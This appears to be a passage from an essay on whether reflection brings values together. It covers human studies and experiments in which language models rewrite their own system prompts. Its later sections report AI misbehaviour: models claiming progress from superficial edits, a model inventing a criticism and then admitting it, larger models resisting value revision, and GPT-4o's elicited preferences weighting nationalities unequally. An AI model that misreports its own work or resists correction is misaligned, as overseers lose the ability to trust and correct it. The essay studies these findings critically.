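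Kindness is the trait people most want to leave alone. This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that self-editing people would become kinder, because refusing a pill for more kindness is different from wanting less of it. Someone who protects the kindness she already has is following the "keep the weight" rule, which does not bring people's motives closer together.

The reluctance also depended on the wording. People were more interested in a drug when an advertising slogan presented it as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, and they no longer preferred pills for the less fundamental traits. Ruth might therefore refuse an edit that would make her kinder but accept the same edit if she thought of it as releasing kindness she already had. Because her answer could change with the description, it is a weak basis for predicting what she would do after years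 of thought.

Goodwin and the psychologist Jessie Sun later studied what people would like to change about themselves. People were less interested in changing their honesty, compassion and fairness than their anxiety, sociability or productivity. Friends and relatives who knew them well mostly agreed about what they should change.

Other research on personality looks more favourable to convergence. The psychologists Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts found that most people they asked wanted to be more outgoing, more conscientious and less anxious, and that those who had least of a trait tended to want more of it. If they all moved towards the same ideal, the gaps between them would shrink, as under the halving rule. But conscientiousness and calm are useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones, so this is mostly agreement on means. People seem less eager to change traits more closely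 tied to their ends.

### Nozick's machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes on her head, feeling as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't remember having plugged in. Other people could use the machines too, so she wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism.

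Most people do refuse the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and only 13 preferred the machine. But not all of the others' reasons support the objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told them to ignore.

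The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking American students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. Only three of the 24 students told that they were really in a maximum-security prison chose reality, and only half of the 24 told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco did. If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, nearly all of the second group should have chosen to leave the machine.

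De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013) describes some of the evidence in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. In one study, students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward and allowed to swap, but only about a tenth did. In another, electricity customers with reliable, expensive power and those with cheaper, less reliable power mostly preferred the arrangement they had, and only 6 per cent of either group wanted the other group's. People seem to value a possible gain about half as much as avoiding a loss of the same size.

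Suppose a real life is worth 10 to Ruth and a machine life 18, and she counts whatever she gives up double. If she starts in reality, she compares a loss of 20 with a gain of 18 and stays. If she starts in the machine, she compares a loss of 36 with a gain of 10 and stays again. An observer might conclude that she loves reality in the first case and pleasure in the second, when she only dislikes moving. She might likewise keep her grudge, or her love of money, only because she already has it, and it would look like a fixed point of careful reflection.

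De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove the bias toward the familiar life, because that life is now the one in the machine. Weijers tried to make both lives equally familiar by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. Of 77 students, 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

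That is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's original offer. In Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of slides, the difference has three parts. Removing distractions from the story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality for another 12. So attachment to the status quo matters, but on these figures the last step, which isolates it best, explains less than a third of the gap. (Choosing for a stranger may weaken the attachment too, along with much else.)

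Some of the apparent inertia may be attachment to loved ones. In De Brigard's stories, leaving the machine meant leaving everyone the person knew. Weijers therefore asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a machine that would give them far more enjoyable lives, with enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought they should. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group thought they should accept. The second group would lose their real relationships whichever option they chose, which may explain some of the difference. But some of it may also have arisen because people took their family and friends' choice as a recommendation.

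Rowland (2017) also points out, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, that Boris's machine life is much more pleasant than his real one, so somebody could value reality and still think he should choose the machine. Rowland rewrote the story so that the two lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 chose reality for Boris, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

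| Version | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life is a prison | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life is luxury in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |
| Weijers's 2018 offer | 42% |
| The same offer, after family and friends have accepted | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven's short version of the machine | 29% |
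| Hindriks and Douven's pill | 53% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself. His result therefore seems sound, but it shows less than its size suggests. Boris loses no happiness if people choose reality for him, so, as with Campolo's second button, the answers show only that people give reality some weight. The 45 per cent who kept the unhappier Boris in reality are better evidence, because they were giving up a lot of pleasure on his behalf.

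Of these offers, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's pill, in the last row, is the closest to the kind of edit Ruth makes. It would change how a person feels but leave her among real people and things, so a desire for contact with reality can't be her reason for refusing it. She may instead want her feelings to fit her circumstances, for example to be sad at funerals. About half of those asked accepted the pill, so people disagreed about getting happiness this way even though the wish for happiness is widely shared.

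The philosopher Basil Smith objects that people filling in a questionnaire can't share the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The encyclopedia replies that calm people may judge better. That is a reasonable answer to whether reality is valuable, but not to what Ruth would do if she had the kit. De Brigard returns to the subject in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people may refuse simply because they dislike risk. He also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users say they find meaning. Those users have at least made a real choice, although they can log off.

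### Patients with a button

A few patients have been able to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. Around 1970 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man's brain and gave him a button that activated them. Heath was also trying to change the man's sexual orientation, which would be indefensible today. The patient pressed the button more than a thousand times in a single session and protested when the staff took it away. In 1986 doctors described a woman who had received an electrode to treat her chronic pain. She stimulated her brain all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged relatives to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

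These cases may be weak evidence that a person who could produce pleasure directly would do nothing else, because they may not have involved much pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He suspects that Heath's electrodes mostly produced wanting, since the patient's reports contain little clear evidence of intense pleasure. Berridge has found that wanting and liking depend on partly different systems in the brain. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger, won't cross a cage to eat and will starve beside their food, but they still lick their lips as other rats do when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Rats with extra dopamine work harder for sugar without showing any more sign of enjoying it.

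If he is right, an agent could press a button forever without being happy or approving of what it did. The woman who begged her relatives to hide the device resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her behaviour had settled into a pattern that she would have removed on her better days. Her repeated choices are therefore poor evidence of which desires she would have chosen to have. The cases are also very rare, and the patients were already ill when they received the device.

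Ruth could make a related mistake with her kit. Suppose she raises how much she wants music by 10 but leaves how much she likes it unchanged. Tomorrow she will buy concert tickets compulsively and be no happier at the concerts than before. If she judges the edit by how eagerly she goes to concerts, she will think it succeeded. To aim at happiness, she would have to check how the music felt, and her stronger desire for music might make her impatient with checking.

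### Talking it over

Some of the most encouraging evidence that reflection brings people together comes from deliberative polls, designed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants spend a few days discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts, then take the survey again.

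In 2019 about five hundred American voters met in Texas to deliberate over a long weekend. Beforehand, roughly four in five of the Republicans thought that undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country before applying to live in it legally; afterwards, roughly two in five did. Democrats became much less supportive of some expensive proposals, including a government bond for every newborn child. Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together on many of the questions that had divided them most.

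However, the organisers had arranged conditions that favour agreement. Everyone read the same papers, heard the same experts and sat with people from the other party. People can converge because they went through the same process. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment in Colorado. They had residents of liberal Boulder discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions only with each other, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs do the same. Boulder's groups became more liberal, most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and people within each group came to agree more. Deliberation can evidently lead people towards one position or two, depending on who takes part.

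The opinions that changed in Texas were also about policies, which are mostly means to other goals. A Republican who learns that deportation would cost more than he thought can stop supporting it and still care about the same things. To find out whether the voters' final goals had changed, researchers would have to ask what they wanted the policies for, and ask again years later, because the effect of a weekend among friendly strangers may wear off.

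### Philosophers and the order of questions

Professional philosophers have argued about ethics for decades rather than a weekend, and they still disagree about what makes an act right. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, they split roughly into thirds between the main families of ethical theory, which base ethics on consequences, on duties and on character. They agreed more about the experience machine, which about three-quarters said they would refuse and only about one in eight said they would enter.

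The agreement about the experience machine may come from teaching rather than insight, since textbooks have told students for forty years that nobody should plug in. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested whether philosophers handle the thought experiment better than other people. The philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople had ignored part of the story or added something to it.

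In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for a more basic kind of stability. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can push a man off a footbridge into its path. People who read the footbridge case first are more likely to judge the two cases alike. Philosophers showed this effect about as strongly as everyone else.

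The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. This is a small example of path dependence, because two philosophers with the same views could accept different principles after reading the same two cases in opposite orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later described the evidence about principles as tentative, because the effect appeared for some principles and not others.

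Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

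Besides the trolley cases, everyone read about disasters such as a disease that will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would live under each programme, and others read how many would die. People usually prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

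Philosophers were as susceptible as the comparison group to this change of wording and to the order of the cases. The enforced delay made no detectable difference. Already knowing the trolley problem, having held a stable opinion on it beforehand, or claiming expertise on the issues in question didn't help either. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

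Fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect, and participants could easily have spent it thinking about something else. The results for self-described experts are more worrying, because many had presumably thought about these cases for years. The experiment measured verdicts on puzzles, though, not what people care about. A philosopher whose rating of the footbridge case changes with the order of the questions will probably love her daughter just as much either way. But the finding does weaken the hope that people who reflect would approach one answer simply by thinking harder, since their thinking still depends on things they would themselves call irrelevant.

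### Forty years of national values

Many social scientists expected societies' values to become more alike over the decades as people argued, travelled, grew richer and watched each other's films. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries have answered the same questions since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries over seven rounds of the survey, up to 2022.

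The study scored answers about each of 40 values from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the country averages were spread. The spread tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 values. The largest increases concerned personal freedom and obedience. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether obedience is important in children.

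In the first surveys of each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. The gap grew from 7 points to 31, and Pakistanis are now the more likely to name obedience.

Changes in which countries took part could produce a false trend, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were also more distinctive in the later decades than in the 1990s. Distinctiveness did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

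Growing richer had different effects in different places. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. The average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. The two became more alike in how many people named responsibility as an important quality in children. That share rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5.

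A widening gap doesn't rule out convergence later, because two societies may be moving towards the same position at different speeds. Suppose both start at 0.3 on some value and move towards 1. One covers 30 per cent of the remaining distance each decade, and the other 10 per cent. The gap between them widens for about five decades, then shrinks towards zero.

| Decades passed | Faster society | Slower society | Gap |
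|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

An observer would see only divergence for the first fifty years. Canada and Hong Kong could fit this pattern on homosexuality, but Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Average support for the personal freedoms that most divided countries rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. So slowness alone is a poor explanation for the whole trend.

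Meanwhile, neighbouring countries grew more alike in their values. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also tended to share values, even after Jackson and Medvedev controlled for income and geography. People seem to pick up values from those around them, so a region's values can converge without anyone examining their motives.

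The survey therefore tests whether modern life makes values converge, not what people would want after informed reflection. Its 40 questions also cover only part of what people value. The seven on which countries diverged most concern obedience in children and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable. An Australian and a Pakistani can disagree on all seven and still both want anaesthesia for an operation. They would probably agree on that without any reflection, because they have the same kind of nervous system.

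## Experiments with language models that revise themselves

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of writing to produce text of its own. Researchers can let one revise itself, then restart it from the same point to see whether it ends up in the same place. They can't do this with Ruth, because nobody can reset her motives. Before each conversation, chatbots built on these models usually read a system prompt, a set of instructions about what the chatbot is and how it should behave. A model that can rewrite its own system prompt can change how it behaves from then on, within the limits of its training.

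Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models revise themselves: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google.

### A loop with an empty start

Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model read it, drafted a new one, and tested the draft in conversations where it played a user and a copy of itself answered with the draft as its system prompt. After writing an evaluation, it could discard the draft, adopt it as the next version, or end the run by declaring that further changes wouldn't help. If it adopted the draft, it left the next version a message about what it had changed and why, and the loop began again. Most runs allowed up to 20 versions.

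In freedom mode, Stroganov assigned no goal and told the model that it could do anything with these tools, or nothing. In happiness mode he asked it to create a happier version of itself, and in improvement mode a better one. He let the model decide what "happier" and "better" meant, and made clear in every mode that it could stop. He ran each model three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

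### Which models stopped

Stroganov says a model has converged when it declares that it has finished revising its prompt. Such a run has at most reached a fixed point, since two models can both stop changing and still have quite different prompts. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which each model stopped.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
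| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 18 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The two Claude models always stopped revising, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let one of its improvement runs continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

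In the runs that continued, the models often made only superficial changes or returned to earlier ideas. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o described a "remarkable evolution" in its empathy, but it had mostly replaced words like "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic". Grok-4 described adding the words "health literacy" to a list as a genuine step forward. In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro named itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener after writing that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Later it described the Gardener's responsibilities as a burden and changed character again. The same few characters came back every four or five versions.

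A model that stops early is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus discarded 72 per cent of its drafts, and GPT-4o under 4 per cent. In one freedom run, Opus wrote that it had tried 19 scenarios without finding a clear failure and so had no reason to change. An agent with that habit would stop near almost any starting point, whether its motives were admirable or not, as under the "keep the weight" rule.

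### With no goal assigned

Freedom mode is the closest test of what a model would choose for itself. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from these runs for families of related words. On average, 91 per cent of a run's prompts contained a word related to helpfulness, 67 per cent one related to curiosity, and 63 per cent one related to honesty. These figures are upper limits, since a prompt counted towards helpfulness if "support" or "useful" appeared anywhere in it. A search for words about domination, deception and seeking power found none. Where "harm" appeared, the model had written an instruction to avoid or refuse it.

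No model tried to make itself happy in this mode. If every reflecting agent came to put happiness first, we might have seen some sign of it in at least one of these runs. But this is weak evidence against the claim about agents that have feelings, because the models may have no feelings to improve.

The helpfulness is weak evidence too. A company had already trained each of these models to be an assistant, and an assistant asked to write its own instructions will naturally mention helping people. Those instructions also don't show whether the model cares about the people it helps or helps them for some other reason.

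Across all three modes, Stroganov counted 2,131 distinct sentences in the prompts about "the user" and only 187 about people or humanity in general. When the Claude models mentioned people in general, they tended to present them as partners whose choices deserve respect. Grok-4 presented them as beneficiaries of scientific progress, and GPT-5.1 as possible victims in need of protection. These attitudes could lead the models to respond quite differently to someone who wanted to take a foolish risk.

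### Told to be happier

For the 18 happiness runs, Stroganov had a language model split each final prompt into separate statements and label each one as moving towards something good, such as curiosity, or away from something bad, such as pressure to perform.

| Model | Towards a good | Away from a pain | Share towards a good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 0 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 52 | 1 | 98% |
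| Gemini-3 Pro | 62 | 12 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 14 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 294 | 114 | 72% |

The models wrote far more about goods than about pains, but this doesn't show that they would give up more to gain a good than to escape a pain. A person asked to describe a happy life will probably mention friends and music before the absence of toothache, even if a toothache would ruin everything else.

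The models also described happiness differently. The Claude models wrote mainly about curiosity, honesty and clarity, while GPT-4o and Grok-4 wrote mainly about contentment and play. GPT-5.1 wrote prompts of up to 2,813 words that gave it permission to feel glad, to stop, and to like how it works. One Claude Sonnet run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

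The user, whom the models were supposed to be helping, appeared on average in 99 per cent of a run's prompts in improvement mode, 72 per cent in freedom mode and 31 per cent in happiness mode. For the Claude models, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, the figure in happiness mode was below 10 per cent. A model might keep helping people without writing about it, and "Thinking together" presumably involves someone else. Still, if a commitment to helping drops out of the prompt when the task changes, it doesn't look much like a final goal.

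The models' statements about their own contentment may also be unreliable, because a model can be wrong even about the words in its own prompt. In one test conversation, a copy of Claude Opus complained that its instructions repeated the word "sycophancy" too often. The word wasn't in them, and when the tester pointed this out, the copy agreed that it had made the criticism up.

### Whether they ended in the same place

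Stroganov compared the first and final prompts of all 54 runs to see which values the models shared. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as something to embrace in at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness narrowly missed this threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. Other values were more particular to one model, such as admitting uncertainty for Claude Opus and playfulness for Grok-4. The three shared values already appeared in the models' first prompts, so the models didn't need many rounds of revision to reach them.

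To test for attractors, he sorted value words into 14 families and recorded which families each final prompt contained. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If one prompt contains honesty, curiosity, clarity and care, and another contains honesty, curiosity and play, they share two of the five families, so their overlap is 0.4.

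Pairs of final prompts by the same model overlapped by 0.587 on average, compared with 0.476 for pairs by different models. When Stroganov shuffled the models' names among the prompts 5,000 times, pairs with the same name averaged 0.493, so the greater similarity between prompts by the same model was very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was strongest for GPT-5.1, at 0.77, and weakest for Claude Sonnet, at 0.28.

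Each model therefore tends to end up with roughly the same values whenever it starts from an empty prompt. No run started from any other prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a model would reach those values from elsewhere. Testing for a basin of attraction would require starting a model from several different prompts, perhaps a greedy one, a cruel one and a saintly one, and seeing whether it moved towards the same values from all of them.

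The six models could also count as six starting points, since their training differed. If so, the result is evidence against a single attractor, because the models still differed after revising themselves. The overlap of 0.476 between models isn't clearly a sign of agreement, since two prompts that each picked nine of the 14 families at random would overlap by about 0.48. The values that appeared in most runs of every model are better evidence that the models have something in common.

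Stroganov also asked the models three neutral questions about values without any system prompt. He could test only five of them because Google no longer offered Gemini-3 Pro. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, by margins ranging from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. These margins are small, partly because most answers mentioned nearly all the families. The results suggest that in the loop, the models mostly wrote down values they had already learned in training.

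### Whether the edits changed anything

Stroganov audited the improvement runs to check whether the edits had affected the models' answers. He took a question that a model had set itself while testing a draft, and had the model answer it once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

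| Model | New version better | Old version better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept rewording its prompts, but its answers changed too little for it to prefer either version. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better by its own earlier standard, and it repeatedly marked the new replies down for being wordier and less concrete.

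The good results for the Claude models came mostly from their first prompts. After that, the models made so few changes that only six comparisons were possible. Two favoured the new version, two the old one, and two neither. Even first prompts didn't reliably help, as they beat having no prompt in nine of 16 comparisons across the five models.

None of the models noticed how weak their own tests were. Stroganov found no case in 631 notes on their edits where a model considered that one answer might have looked better than another by chance. An agent that can't tell whether an edit has worked may drift a long way while believing it is improving, or stop for no good reason.

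### The same author every time

Stroganov's loop gives a model much less power than Ruth has. The model can rewrite its prompt, but not its training or any hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Ruth would be in a similar position if she could leave herself a note each evening about how to behave, but her character stayed the same. If honesty keeps appearing in the prompts, it may be because the same trained model writes them all.

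A prompt can still change a model's outlook a lot. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a survey about reality, human nature and society. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care changed the models' answers on more than half of the survey's positions. Telling them "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" also changed many answers, especially on moral and social matters. The models in Stroganov's loop could probably have given themselves quite different outlooks, but mostly didn't. To find out whether they would return from such an outlook, somebody would have to start the loop with the tax accountant prompt.

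Stroganov calls the study exploratory because each model had only three runs in each mode, so one different result would change its stopping rate by 33 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, did much of the sorting of values, and Claude also helped write the paper. Most of the measurements concern what the prompts contain, and the audit compares only the quality of answers to questions that the models set themselves. A model could therefore write in every version that it values honesty and still lie when given a reason to.

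### Two copies in conversation

Two copies of the same model can also drift towards a recurring state when they talk to each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report on testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls one such state the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The company described it as a "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration, existential questioning, and spiritual/mystical themes" (quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss*, 2025). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the report as finding this in more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude. The copies began with philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and ended up using symbols and very few different words. In a sample from the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, they exchange the greeting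 "Namaste" and then write only "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]".

This is an attractor for conversations. Each message leads to the next, but neither copy is deciding which motives to have. This may happen because each copy repeats the other's warmth and adds a little more. If every reply is 10 per cent warmer than the one before, the warmth grows about seventeenfold in 30 replies. Two polite people can take ten minutes to end a phone call in much the same way, without either wanting to stay on the phone. Claude's descriptions of the state as joyful don't show that it was aiming for joy, because it might describe many other states that way if a conversation led there.

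Ko and Geiping looked for similar states in other models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers so that replies with similar content and style would be close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started in a region shared by all the models and moved towards one characteristic of that model. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing for and against. When some of the debates were repeated, they moved to roughly the same regions again.

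Ko and Geiping's score for how far apart these regions are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average already includes the spread within both sets, so the score can't fall below 1, and two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence than the score.

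When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed its partners a good deal but changed little itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. If agents revised their motives together, the final motives might depend on which agent was most persuasive, as well as on their reasons.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had six models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Several reached the bliss state, so it isn't unique to Claude. This may not conflict with Ko and Geiping's finding that each model has its own end region, because the 60-message conversations were longer, and two models could both end up expressing gratitude in recognisably different styles.

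After one of these conversations, the models also gave safe responses to harmful requests more often, and the safest responses overall came after conversations that had reached the bliss state. But the models still had the whole conversation in their context when they answered, so the effect might disappear in a new conversation.

### Whether more capable models agree more

Researchers can also compare models of different ability. If better reasoning leads to shared values, more capable models should agree with each other more than less capable models do, even without a chance to revise themselves.

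In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Because models sometimes answered inconsistently, they represented each value as a normal distribution instead of a single number. If two outcomes' distributions both have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the model would be expected to choose the higher-valued outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

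The larger the models were, the more similar their values were. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much of the same text.

Some of the increase may come from a drop in measurement noise. Small models answer more erratically, which makes any two of them look less alike than they are. Suppose two models' real values have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in each model's measured values is noise, the measured correlation will be only about 0.45. If a tenth is noise, it will be 0.81. The models would appear to converge as they became more consistent, even if their values hadn't changed.

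Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these futures when the reversed preference was strong. The theorem about realistic agents would lead us to expect this. It also suggests that more capable models would be less willing to revise their values, whatever those are.

Some of the values implied by language models' choices are unattractive. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. If such a model wrote a prompt describing its own values, it might leave out both preferences.

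### Nearer to people, or further away

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, seems to have found divergence. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. For almost every company, the more capable models were further from the human ratings. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. Models from the same company also tended to resemble each other.

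Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, reports that larger models make moral judgments closer to people's. He used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. For each of 75 model configurations, he measured how much the choice depended on nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. He then calculated how far this pattern was from the average pattern in 40 million decisions by people around the world. The distance was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase only halved it.

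These results can all be true, because models can become more like each other while moving away from people. In the following invented scores for three small and three large models, the average person scores 0.

| Test | Models | Scores | Average gap between models | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Small | −2, 1, 3 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Loyalty | Large | 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
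| Car crashes | Small | −3, 1, 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Car crashes | Large | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The larger models agree with each other more on both tests, but they agree with people less on loyalty and more on crashes. Someone who measured only agreement with people would report divergence on loyalty and convergence on crashes.

The human comparison groups also differed. Kirgis used a sample of Americans, while Takemoto's figures come from volunteers, mostly in the West, across 233 countries and territories. Some of the disagreement may still be real. Kirgis found that models from different companies differ systematically, while Mazeika and colleagues found that large models become more alike across different families. But the 500 outcomes cover much more than morality, so models could agree about most of them and still differ over loyalty.

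Takemoto also found that the largest models varied less in their distance from people. He suggests that these models may be moving towards a moral outlook that reflects the whole range of their training data, or may only be answering more consistently. His data don't show which explanation is right.

Of these studies, his comparison of models that reason at length before answering with models that don't comes closest to testing reflection. He estimates that extended reasoning brought a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) about 30 per cent closer to people's choices, and a model with 100 billion about 9 per cent closer. But people's choices in the Moral Machine depended partly on the victims' fitness and social status, and careful moral reflection might not lead to closer agreement with them.

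### Impartial concern on a questionnaire

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested something closer to impartial concern. They gave 15 models a psychological questionnaire in which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with nine statements. Some are about making sacrifices to help strangers, such as giving away money one doesn't really need. Others are about harming innocent people for a greater good.

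Most models agreed with the statements about helping more than people did, and rejected those about harm more firmly. But the larger models agreed less strongly with the statements about helping. People averaged 3.65 on these, the small model Gemma 1.1 averaged 6.14, GPT-4 averaged 3.64, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 3.13. If greater ability led towards impartial concern, the larger models should have scored higher than the small one. However, all these models are now old, and a model gives up nothing by agreeing strongly with a statement about generosity. The larger ones may simply have been better at recognizing what the statements demanded.

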